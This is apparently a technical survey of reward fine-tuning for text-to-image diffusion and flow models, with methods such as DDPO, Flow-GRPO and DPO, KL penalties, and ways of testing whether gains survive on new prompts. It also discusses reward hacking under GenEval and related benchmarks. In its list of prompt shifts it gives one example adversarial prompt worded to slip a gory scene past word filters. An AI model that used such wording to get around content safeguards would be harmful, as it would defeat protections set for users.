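# Robustness of reward-fine-tuned image models to new and adversarial prompts

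## How image models are fine-tuned with a reward

Reward fine-tuning is the further training of a finished image model to raise the automatic scores its images receive. The finished model, or base model, has learned from a very large collection of captioned pictures to produce a picture that fits a caption. Because it learned by imitating those pictures, it still fails to follow some captions. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a widely used model, drew the requested number of objects in about half of the test images and put two objects in the requested position in about a quarter. Reward fine-tuning targets such failures directly by using a program, the reward model, to score each new image and changing the image model so that high-scoring images become more likely.

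Fine-tuning often raises the scores by a lot. The same model's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95% after fine-tuning. However, the training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, and people do not write from templates. Whether the improvement holds for other prompts depends partly on how the training works.

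### From noise to an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise remains, then train a neural network to undo those steps. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and applies the network repeatedly, producing slightly cleaner versions $x_{T-1}$, $x_{T-2}$, and so on until it reaches the finished image, $x_0$. The network also receives the text prompt at every pass, so the same starting noise produces different images for different prompts. Most models also strengthen the prompt's influence by running the network both with and without the prompt and amplifying the difference between the outputs.

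Most popular samplers add a little fresh randomness at each step. The network proposes a mean, and the sampler draws the next version from a bell curve (a Gaussian) around it:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise at step $t$.

Flow-matching models, now the dominant kind in image generation, generate images differently. Training blends a real picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in varying proportions, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$, the direction in which the blend moves as $t$ grows. To generate an image, the model starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards to $t=0$. The standard sampler adds no randomness after the start, so the same starting noise and prompt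 always give the same image.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning improves a system that takes actions and receives rewards. The usual algorithms need the probability of each action, but nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image under a diffusion model, because many different sequences of noisy images lead to it. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) therefore treated each denoising step, rather than the whole image, as an action. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, less noisy image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the reward model's score for the finished image, $r(x_0,c)$. Each step is a draw from a known Gaussian, so its exact probability is easy to compute. Fan, Watkins and colleagues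 (2023) independently arrived at the same formulation in *DPOK*.

The method of Black and colleagues, denoising diffusion policy optimisation or DDPO, maximises the average reward over a set of prompts,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c),\ x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]$$

and follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right]$$

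The method generates an image, scores it, and adjusts the weights to make every step that led to the image more probable, in proportion to the score. A second version makes several updates from one batch of images. It multiplies each step's term in the update by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced the image, and it clips that ratio to keep each update small.

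DDPO needs only a number from the reward model and does not depend on how that number was computed, so its developers could train for something as simple as a small file size after JPEG compression. The trainers also choose the prompts, $p(c)$. For the aesthetic-quality task, they used the names of 45 common animals, and the objective contains no term for any other prompt.

### Comparing images within a group

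A raw reward is a poor guide when some prompts are easy and others hard. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that came from language models, deals with this by drawing several images for the same prompt and judging each against the others. For a group of $G$ images with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of image $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

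The counting reward in Flow-GRPO is one minus the ratio of the counting error to the requested count. If four images generated from the prompt "a photo of four giraffes" show four, three, two and one giraffe, the mean reward is 0.625. The standard deviation is about 0.28 when the sum of squared deviations is divided by $G$, as in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

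| Giraffes in the image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to the upper two images and lowers it for the lower two. The division removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 would give the same advantages. A trivial difference in score can therefore change the model as much as a missing giraffe does. If all four images earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

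The advantage replaces the raw reward in the clipped version of the DDPO formula, and every step in generating an image receives the same advantage. Liu, He and Li (2026) consider this a weakness because early steps determine the layout and late steps refine detail, yet both get equal credit. Their survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counts over 200 papers since Flow-GRPO.

### Why a flow model needs added randomness

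GRPO needs variety within the group and a usable probability for each step. The standard flow sampler is deterministic, which makes both hard to get. Once the starting noise is fixed, every later step has one possible outcome, so training can explore only by changing that noise. The step probabilities in the ratio also take a lot of computation.

Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the deterministic rule $dx_t=v_\theta\,dt$ with a random one:

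$$dx_t=\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The last term adds fresh noise. The extra term in the brackets compensates for it, so that at every moment the noisy images have the same overall distribution as under the original sampler. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, as in a diffusion model, so DDPO and GRPO can be used.

Training worked best with a moderate amount of noise. With too little, the model explored little and learned slowly. Too much ruined the images, so the reward fell to zero and training failed. The team also cut the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training, which made training more than four times as fast, and went back to 40 for testing. The ten-step images look worse, but GRPO only has to rank them against each other within each group of 24.

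### Gradients through the reward, and preference pairs

DDPO and GRPO treat the reward model as a black box. If the reward model is itself a neural network, a trainer can instead compute how each pixel should change to raise the score, and pass that gradient back through the denoising steps to update the image model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in a method called DRaFT and reported raising an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. An earlier method, ReFL, from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image from there, and passes the gradient of its score back through that one step. Passing gradients through more steps takes more memory and can make training unstable. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with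 Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the full chain would need about a terabyte of graphics memory, and reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training small add-on weights and recomputing intermediate results. With gradients through the full chain, the model collapsed within two passes over the training data and produced the same image whatever the prompt, so the team randomised how many steps the gradient travels. Clark and colleagues found that the model learned faster with gradients through only the last few steps, or even the last one, than through all of them. These methods all need a differentiable reward, so a hard rule such as "exactly four boxes" has to be replaced with a smooth approximation.

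Preference optimisation does away with the reward model during training. The data are prompts, each with a preferred image $y^+$ and a rejected image $y^-$, and the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in the form that Ma and colleagues give, is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

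where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred image over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. Diffusion-DPO is the adaptation to image diffusion models, and it has to approximate the probabilities, since the exact ones are out of reach. The pairs can come from people, or from a reward model: for a comparison with GRPO, Liu and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring images of each group. In the basic version someone collects the pairs before training starts, so the model gets no verdict on the new mistakes it makes along the way. Online versions draw fresh pairs as training proceeds.

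### The KL penalty

Nothing in a pure reward objective keeps the model close to what it was. Fan and colleagues describe the risk as overfitting to the reward at the expense of the base model's skill. The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write the penalised goal as

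$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

where $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the base model's distribution of images, $q$ the fine-tuned model's, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible $q$ has a simple form:

$$q^*(x)\ \propto\ p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\alpha\big)$$

So the ideal result is the base model with its images reweighted. If one image's reward is a point higher than another's, its frequency relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, when $\alpha=0.5$, and by about 22,000 when $\alpha=0.1$. An image the base model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward advantage is very large. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a fine-tuned model that appears to have learned something new may just be producing images more often that the base model produced rarely.

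The divergence between finished images is as hard to compute as their probabilities. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the divergences at the single denoising steps is never smaller, and they penalise that sum instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_t\mid c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

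The inequality holds on average over the prompts. In Flow-GRPO, each term is the squared difference between the two models' velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise.

The penalty limits drift in any direction, whether the change is good or bad. The average is taken over the training prompts, so nothing in the objective directly limits drift on other prompts. Any restraint there is a side effect of the model using the same weights for all prompts.

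That side effect seems to be real. Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval-style prompts with and without the penalty, then measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate and more varied prompt set. Both versions reached 95% on GenEval. The base model had an automatic quality score of 4.07 on DrawBench. Training without the penalty lowered the score to 2.77, while training with it gave 4.01 but took longer. The drop without the penalty is a case of reward hacking, in which the reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. In another common form, the model loses variety and converges on a few similar high-scoring images. Even with the penalty, the team saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

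### What the rewards measure

The simplest kind of reward model scores how attractive an image is. Black and colleagues used one called the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork. The predictor's only input is the image, so an attractive image scores well even if it doesn't match the prompt.

Human-preference models take the prompt into account. To build ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts from real users and had annotators rank four to nine images for each, which gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The reward model $f$ learns to give the better image $x_i$ a higher number than the worse image $x_j$ for the same prompt $T$, by minimising

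$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f(T,x_i)-f(T,x_j)\big)$$

On prompts held back from training, ImageReward agreed with the annotators' choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. This was close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other, 65.3%. People's preferences vary, and a reward of this kind reflects the tastes of whoever ranked the images. PickScore and HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, are also based on human judgements between pairs of images for the same prompt. The two reward somewhat different images, and Clark and colleagues noticed that HPSv2 generally favoured more colourful and less photographic ones.

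Detector rewards score an image by fixed rules rather than by taste. The GenEval pipeline finds the objects in an image, draws boxes around them, identifies their colours and infers their positions. For colour and position prompts, Flow-GRPO gave part of the reward for the correct number of objects and the rest for the correct colour or position. Rules can also score written text. The prompt asks for a sign with certain words, and a program reads the sign and counts the single-character edits needed to correct it. The reward is one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero, so "OPEM" in place of "OPEN" earns 0.75. These rewards are hard to dispute for what they measure, but they don't measure how good the image looks.

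When no simple rule can score an image, a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, can provide the reward. Black and colleagues had one called LLaVA describe each image, then used the similarity in meaning between the description and the original prompt as the reward. This method works for almost any prompt, but it is limited by what the describing model can recognise.

### How prompts move away from training

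Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training prompts and the prompts it receives in testing or use. Five kinds matter for image models, and a real prompt often mixes several.

- New objects: "a capybara washing dishes", for a model that trained on a short list of common animals without the capybara.
- New wording: "giraffes, exactly four of them, out on the plain", where every training prompt began with "a photo of".
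- New compositions: "a photo of six clocks", after training on two to four objects at a time.
- Unusual styles: "a dim, out-of-focus snapshot of an empty car park", for a model whose reward favours bright and polished pictures.
- Adversarial prompts, written to make the model misbehave: "a man asleep in a pool of red paint", which avoids any forbidden word but aims at a bloody scene.

There are four views of what happens to the gains under such shifts. The most favourable is that fine-tuning teaches general skills, such as counting, that carry over to prompts outside the training set. A more cautious view is that the gains are tied to the training prompts and shrink as new prompts differ more from them in wording and content. Sceptics about the rewards think that the score has improved more than the images have, and that a different judge would find less progress. The last view is that fine-tuning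 makes the model succeed more often at what the base model already got right occasionally, so the gains extend to roughly the prompts where the base model sometimes succeeded.

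## How robustness to new prompts is measured

A robustness test compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on two sets of prompts, one close to the training prompts and one further away. The judge of which images are correct can be a person, an object detector or a vision-language model, and the choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of prompts.

### The test designs

The easiest test uses new prompts from the training template. Liu and colleagues, who trained on the templates of *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), removed any training prompt that repeated a test prompt, including those that only swapped the order of two objects. This rules out little beyond memorisation of whole prompts. *GenEval* takes its objects from a list of 80, which allows 3,160 pairs, so a pair can be new even though the model has trained on both objects many times. A good result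 on such prompts mostly shows that training worked, and is useful mainly as a baseline for harder tests.

A stricter design holds back whole classes of objects. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 60 of the classes and tested on the other 20. A model that counts and places the held-out objects correctly has learned something that applies beyond the 60 training classes. However, these objects are new only to the fine-tuning, since the base model already drew single objects from the held-out classes correctly in 96% of images. The wording and the detector also stay the same, so this design can't test objects the detector can't recognize. Holding back numbers instead of objects also changes the difficulty. The base model drew the correct number of objects in half of its images for prompts with two to four objects, but in only 13% for prompts with five or six.

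Running the model on a different benchmark is closer to real use. The objects, wording and combinations all change at once, and usually the judge does too. A gain that persists is stronger evidence of robustness than any narrower test can give, but if the gain disappears, the tester doesn't know which change was responsible.

Rewording a prompt without changing its content can in principle isolate prompt overfitting, the dependence of a model's improvement on the wording of its training prompts, but the new wording can also make the task easier. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge images generated from the original GenEval prompts and from longer, more detailed versions of them. The share of correct images from FLUX.1-dev, a popular flow model, rose from 73% with the original prompts to 95% with the longer ones. A base model could therefore catch up with its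 fine-tuned version on reworded prompts even if the fine-tuned model has not overfit. Longer prompts can also be a problem because FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a text encoder that cuts prompts off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Researchers can also score the images with reward models that were not used in training. Exploiting a weakness in one reward model may not raise the score under another, but it is hard to know how independent the two are. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the other quality scores held up, probably because they overlap with PickScore. However, the model produced nearly identical images from different starting noise, a loss of diversity that scores for single images cannot detect.

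Disagreement between scores is also hard to interpret. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) compared PickScore with GenEval 2, a newer test of prompt-following, on 307,772 images from four strong models. The two scores ranked pairs of images for the same prompt in the same order 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on the model, which is barely above chance. A lower PickScore is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to generate the requested number of objects.

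Asking people which of two images they prefer can catch flaws that automatic scores miss, but it mixes beauty with faithfulness to the prompt. A model can win with an attractive picture of three giraffes when the prompt asks for four. Kamath and colleagues therefore asked annotators separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. People also seem to agree more about correctness than about taste. In the original GenEval study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% of images, compared with 65% for ImageReward's preference rankings.

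For adversarial prompts, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of these prompts that produce the forbidden kind of image. This rate also depends on how well the model follows prompts in general. A model that has become worse at following them will produce fewer forbidden images, and one that has improved may produce more even if its safety training has not weakened. The test therefore needs harmless prompts of similar difficulty alongside the harmful ones. Attacks tuned against the base model can also make the rate misleading, because they may fail on any model with different weights.

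### The retained share of the gain

Some prompts are harder than others for every model, so a raw score on shifted prompts is a poor measure of robustness. The retained share of the gain allows for this by dividing the fine-tuned model's lead on shifted prompts by its lead on training-like prompts:

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{R_{\text{shift}}-B_{\text{shift}}}{R_{\text{train}}-B_{\text{train}}}$$

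Here $R$ is the fine-tuned model's score and $B$ is the base model's. At 100%, the fine-tuned model keeps its whole lead over the base model. At zero it is no better than the base model, and below zero it is worse. The two examples below are invented.

| Invented example | Base, training-like | Fine-tuned, training-like | Base, shifted | Fine-tuned, shifted | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
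| Harder new prompts | 60% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Easier new prompts | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

With the harder prompts, the fine-tuned and base models' scores both fall by 30 points, so the fine-tuned model keeps its 20-point lead. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned model's score would wrongly conclude that the training had failed to carry over. With the easier prompts, the fine-tuned model still scores 80%, which would look like perfect robustness on its own, but the base model also scores 80%, so the fine-tuning has added nothing.

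The ratio can also mislead, most obviously when scores are near a ceiling. Suppose fine-tuning lifts a model from 60% to 80% on familiar prompts and from 90% to 95% on shifted ones. The retained share is 25%, yet fine-tuning halves the errors on both sets. Very low scores are also a problem. In Kamath and colleagues' study, the best of the eight models got only 4% of the most complex GenEval 2 prompts right. If a base model and its fine-tuned version both fail almost every prompt, the lead is close to zero whatever the model has learned.

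On GenEval 2, Yu and Lu's base models already scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on 11.6% to 18.8% of the prompts, leaving little room for improvement on those prompts. They therefore concentrated on a subset where the base models still failed. This selection can exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning, because a base model fails some prompts by chance and would do better on a second attempt. A fair comparison needs new images from the base model, generated after the subset is chosen.

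A small denominator makes the retained share just as unreliable. In Flow-GRPO, accuracy on single-object prompts rose from 98% to 100% in the main experiment and from 96% to 100% on the held-out classes. That gives a retained share of 200%, which is meaningless because Ghosh and colleagues found that overall GenEval scores vary by one or two points between random seeds. The overall scores give a more believable 81%, a gain of 26 points divided by a gain of 32. But the two gains come from different training runs, since the model for the held-out test was trained on only 60 classes. It would be better to divide by that model's own gain on those 60 classes.

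The base model also has to run under the same settings throughout. FLUX.1-dev scored 66% on GenEval in the comparison by Liu and colleagues and 63% in the audit by Kamath and colleagues, a difference that might come from settings or chance. In the same audit, it scored 80% with the longer prompts. Someone who tested a base model on short prompts and its fine-tuned version on long ones could therefore report a gain of 17 points even if the training had no effect. If a different judge scores the shifted prompts, the ratio compares points that don't measure the same thing.

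### How the benchmarks score an image

GenEval has 553 prompts built from six templates, such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", and the standard procedure generates four images for each. The prompts use the 80 object types labelled in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs on which GenEval's object detector was trained. GenEval counts only high-confidence detections and determines positions from the centres of the detected boxes. To identify a colour, it crops the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. GenEval averages the results within each of the six tasks and then across the tasks.

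*T2I-CompBench++* (2023) is much larger, with 1,000 prompts in each of eight categories: colour, shape, texture, 2D position, 3D position, other relations, number, and complex combinations. Each category has 700 training prompts and 300 test prompts, and the test prompts include combinations that don't occur in training. Fixed rules produced some of the prompts and ChatGPT wrote others. Specialised tools, such as object detectors and image-text matching models, score each category separately. A model trained on GenEval-style prompts will find many of the objects and phrasings new, but it will already have seen prompts about colours, counts and positions. *CompAlign* (2025) criticises the benchmark because its prompts rarely include more than two objects and use only simple spatial relations.

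UniGenBench is even further from GenEval's templates. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 600 prompts on varied themes, each with one to five explicit points to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, judges each point separately. The points cover ten broad abilities and 27 narrower ones, including facial expressions, negation, pronouns and logical reasoning, which GenEval's templates don't test. An extended edition, *UniGenBench++* (2025), has short and long versions of the prompts in English and Chinese, so it can also test robustness to wording. It includes an evaluation model that researchers can run offline, so they don't have to rely on a commercial judge that a company can change or withdraw. Strong models already do well on the style and world-knowledge prompts, so those prompts leave little room to measure improvement.

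GenEval 2 keeps the templates but makes the combinations harder. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO, and the counts go up to seven. A vision-language model answers one question per atom, and the scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses the probability $p_k$ that it gives to the correct answer:

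$$\text{atom score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\qquad\qquad \text{prompt score}=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{N}p_k\Big)^{1/N}$$

The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" is split into seven questions. FLUX.1-dev drew an image with the right objects, colour, material and position but the wrong number of both bicycles and cows. Its atom score is 0.71, but its prompt score is only 0.01 because the prompt score is a product, and a near-zero probability on any atom makes the whole product small. A model can therefore look mostly right or almost entirely wrong depending on which average is used.

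| Benchmark | Test prompts | Judge | What changes for a model trained on GenEval-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 553 | Object detector and CLIP | Only the particular combinations |
| GenEval 2 | 800 | Vision-language model, one question per atom | More elements per prompt, half the objects, the judge |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 2,400 | Specialised tools | Objects, some of the wording, several skills, the judge |
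| UniGenBench | 600 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one to five points per prompt | Almost everything |

### Benchmark drift

GenEval matched human judgments fairly well when it came out. Ghosh and colleagues compared its results with human annotations on 1,200 images and found 83% agreement, rising to 91% on images where all the annotators agreed. Even then, they warned that the detector was less reliable on overlapping objects and simple artistic renderings.

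Kamath and colleagues repeated the exercise two years later on eight models, collecting 23,226 judgements, with three people judging each image. They use the term "benchmark drift" for the growing gap between an automatic judge's results and human judgement as the automatic judge ages. These are their results for seven of the models on the original prompts, with the gap rounded to whole points.

| Model | GenEval's score | Human score | Gap in points |
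|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 18 |

The errors are large enough that GenEval ranks Gemini behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked it first. With the longer prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images, so GenEval can measure little further improvement in the strongest models.

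Kamath and colleagues attribute this to newer models producing images that look less like COCO photographs. Dining tables in COCO are usually shown from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector labelled a table drawn by Bagel as a bench. It also labelled a toothbrush, correctly placed above a bus, as a bird.

However, much of the widening gap could arise without the detector becoming less reliable. Suppose it still misjudges 17% of images, as it did at release, and is equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect ones. A model with 42.5% correct images would then score 45%, and one with 93.1% would score 78%, both close to what GenEval reported. As models improve, the detector wrongly rejects more images and wrongly accepts fewer, so the two kinds of error no longer cancel out.

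A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence of real drift. Kamath and colleagues used three generations of the Qwen vision-language model as judges and asked each a single question about the whole prompt. Each judge told correct images from incorrect ones well when the image model was older than the judge, but less well when the image model was newer. Asking about each atom separately reduced the decline. Soft-TIFA is still an imperfect substitute for human annotators. It gave Gemini a prompt score of 44.6 on GenEval 2, but annotators accepted only 31% of the images.

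A later check also suggests that GenEval rejects many images that match their prompts. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to steer image models without retraining them, reports that GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 (84%) met the prompt. The review covered only failures, so it could raise the score but not lower it, and it relied on another automatic judge.

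For a model fine-tuned on GenEval, the detector's mistakes are part of the training signal. If the detector rejects 17% of correct images, a model that makes no mistakes would score about 83%, yet Flow-GRPO reached 95%. The error rate may well differ for that model's images, but the most likely explanation is that it learned to draw objects in the way the detector recognises most easily, in addition to whatever it learned about counting and placing them. This could be harmless if it just means a more conventional view of a table, but it is worse if the model learns to avoid correct layouts, such as a suitcase under a table, because the overlapping boxes confuse the scoring. The audit by Kamath and colleagues can't show which happened, since it doesn't compare a model before and after training on GenEval.

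Scores on other benchmarks give some indication of what a model loses in fine-tuning. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, trained two base models with several algorithms and averaged each resulting model's scores over three other benchmarks, including UniGenBench++. All five models trained on the GenEval reward scored below their base model, and the worst fell from 78.4 to 51.9. Three of the four models trained on GenEval 2 scored above their base model.

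The detector may not be the only cause. The GenEval 2 models trained on different prompts as well as a different reward, and their reward and the final tests both used judges from the Qwen family, which may share mistakes. Their images also scored lower on human-preference measures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average ImageReward score fell from 0.74 to 0.24 with one algorithm. The collapse after training on GenEval is also much worse than what Liu and colleagues saw. With a KL penalty, their GenEval-trained model improved its ImageReward score on DrawBench from 0.87 to 1.03, while the equivalent model in Tan and colleagues' comparison dropped from 0.74 to −1.32 on other prompts. Details of the training, perhaps the strength of the KL penalty, must matter a great deal.

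### What a sound test needs

The first requirement is to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it started from, using the same prompts, number of denoising steps and treatment of the prompt text. Published scores for the base model are a poor substitute because they can vary, as they do for FLUX.1-dev.

Each prompt also needs to be tested with several random seeds. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports that, with one image per prompt, its prompt score had a random error of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt reduced this to 0.6 and 1.2 points. Even these smaller errors matter for the retained share, which combines four scores. If each score has an independent error of 1.2 points, a retained share of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the original gain was 32 points.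 When the gain was only 5 points, the standard error is about 43 percentage points, and the result is nearly worthless. These seeds vary only the images, so a careful tester would repeat the training too.

The judge should work differently from the reward and preferably be trained on different data. Yu and Lu kept their training prompts separate from the test prompts, but they tested on GenEval 2 after building their reward on its scoring method. They also tested on a second benchmark for overall image quality, which helps. But a second automatic judge isn't always enough, because two judges can err in opposite directions.

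People therefore need to check at least a sample of the images. The annotators shouldn't know which model made an image, and they should see images that the automatic judge passed as well as ones it failed, from both models and both sets of prompts. The sample doesn't have to be enormous. Ghosh and colleagues used 400 images from each source. If two models both get about 80% right, a sample of that size gives a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points on the difference between them. That is small enough to confirm a gain of 20 points but far too large to confirm a gain of 3.

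## The case that the gains carry over to new prompts

The most favourable view is that reward fine-tuning teaches an image model general skills. A model that has learned to draw exactly three dogs should also be better at drawing exactly three of anything, including objects that never came up during fine-tuning. The supporting evidence goes back to 2023, and the newer experiments are much stronger than the early ones.

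Since the training objective covers only the training prompts, any carry-over has to come from the weights that all prompts share. Trainers often adjust only a small add-on to those weights. Prabhudesai and colleagues, for instance, kept each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trained two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it:

$$h=Wx+BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to a layer and $h$ is its output. The add-on had about 800,000 trainable weights, compared with 800 million in the full network, so it had little capacity to learn a separate rule for every prompt.

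The size of the add-on can't be the whole explanation, because Black and colleagues trained the entire denoising network and still saw changes on new prompts. They kept the text encoder frozen, which may matter more. A frozen encoder presumably represents "capybara" and "hedgehog" similarly, so a change in how the model draws hedgehogs washing dishes will probably affect capybaras too. None of the experiments below tests this mechanism directly.

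### The early experiments

For their prompt-following task, Black and colleagues combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. This gave only 135 possible prompts. They then tested the trained model on prompts outside this set, such as "a capybara washing dishes", which has a new animal, and "a duck taking an exam", which has a new activity. The images followed these prompts better than the base model's did, but they also looked more like cartoons. The only evidence for this task is sample images, so we can't tell how often the model succeeded.

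In a second task, the team used the aesthetic score as the reward and tracked its average on the 45 training animals, 38 other animals and 50 ordinary objects such as toasters, chairs and coffee cups. The improvement carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects, which fits the idea that gains shrink as prompts differ more from the training prompts. However, the aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, and the model had learned to raise its score by turning naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. A model that applied one artistic style to everything would do well on this test without having learned anything about the new subjects.

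The same paper also discusses the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", on which the base model never succeeded. Black and colleagues argue that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed because the model would have had no reward to learn from. The model improved on it anyway, which they attribute to learning from the other prompts, such as those about bears and dogs riding bikes. However, the reward was a graded measure of similarity between the prompt and a description of the image, so a dolphin beside a bicycle may have earned more than a dolphin in the sea. That difference would have given the model something to learn from even without a single success. The team didn't test this by training on the dolphin prompt alone.

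The researchers were puzzled that the gains carried over to new prompts, because they had expected fine-tuning to affect mainly the training prompts. They compared this to a similar surprise in language models, where training on instructions written almost entirely in English also improved performance in other languages.

Fan and colleagues went further in one respect and trained each model on a single prompt, using 20,000 generated images. They then changed one noun, or in one case the second of two:

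| Training prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|
| A green colored rabbit | A green colored cat |
| A cat and a dog | A cat and a cup |
| Four wolves in the park | Four birds in the park |
| A dog on the moon | A lion on the moon |

In the published samples, a model trained only on green rabbits drew green cats when prompted for them, rather than more green rabbits. The fine-tuned models also generally matched the new prompts better than the base model did. But the samples are only a handful of images for four prompts, with no scores. The paper also reports big gains in ImageReward from larger experiments on 104 and 183 prompts, but those gains were measured on the training prompts, so they aren't evidence of carry-over.

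Prabhudesai and colleagues made the first proper comparison of scores on training prompts and new ones. They tested their gradient method, AlignProp, against DDPO and reward-weighted regression, an older method that trains the model on its own images and gives more weight to the high-scoring ones. They trained one set of models on animal names with the aesthetic reward and tested it on other animals. They trained the other set on 2,400 prompts from the HPSv2 collection with the HPSv2 reward and tested it on the remaining 800. The retained shares in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

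| Prompts and method | Training prompts, base → fine-tuned | New prompts, base → fine-tuned | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, reward-weighted regression | 5.73 → 6.21 | 5.64 → 6.04 | 83% |
| Animals, DDPO | 5.73 → 7.18 | 5.64 → 6.82 | 81% |
| Animals, AlignProp | 5.73 → 8.94 | 5.64 → 8.71 | 96% |
| HPSv2, reward-weighted regression | 2.74 → 2.81 | 2.86 → 2.91 | 71% |
| HPSv2, DDPO | 2.74 → 2.87 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 54% |
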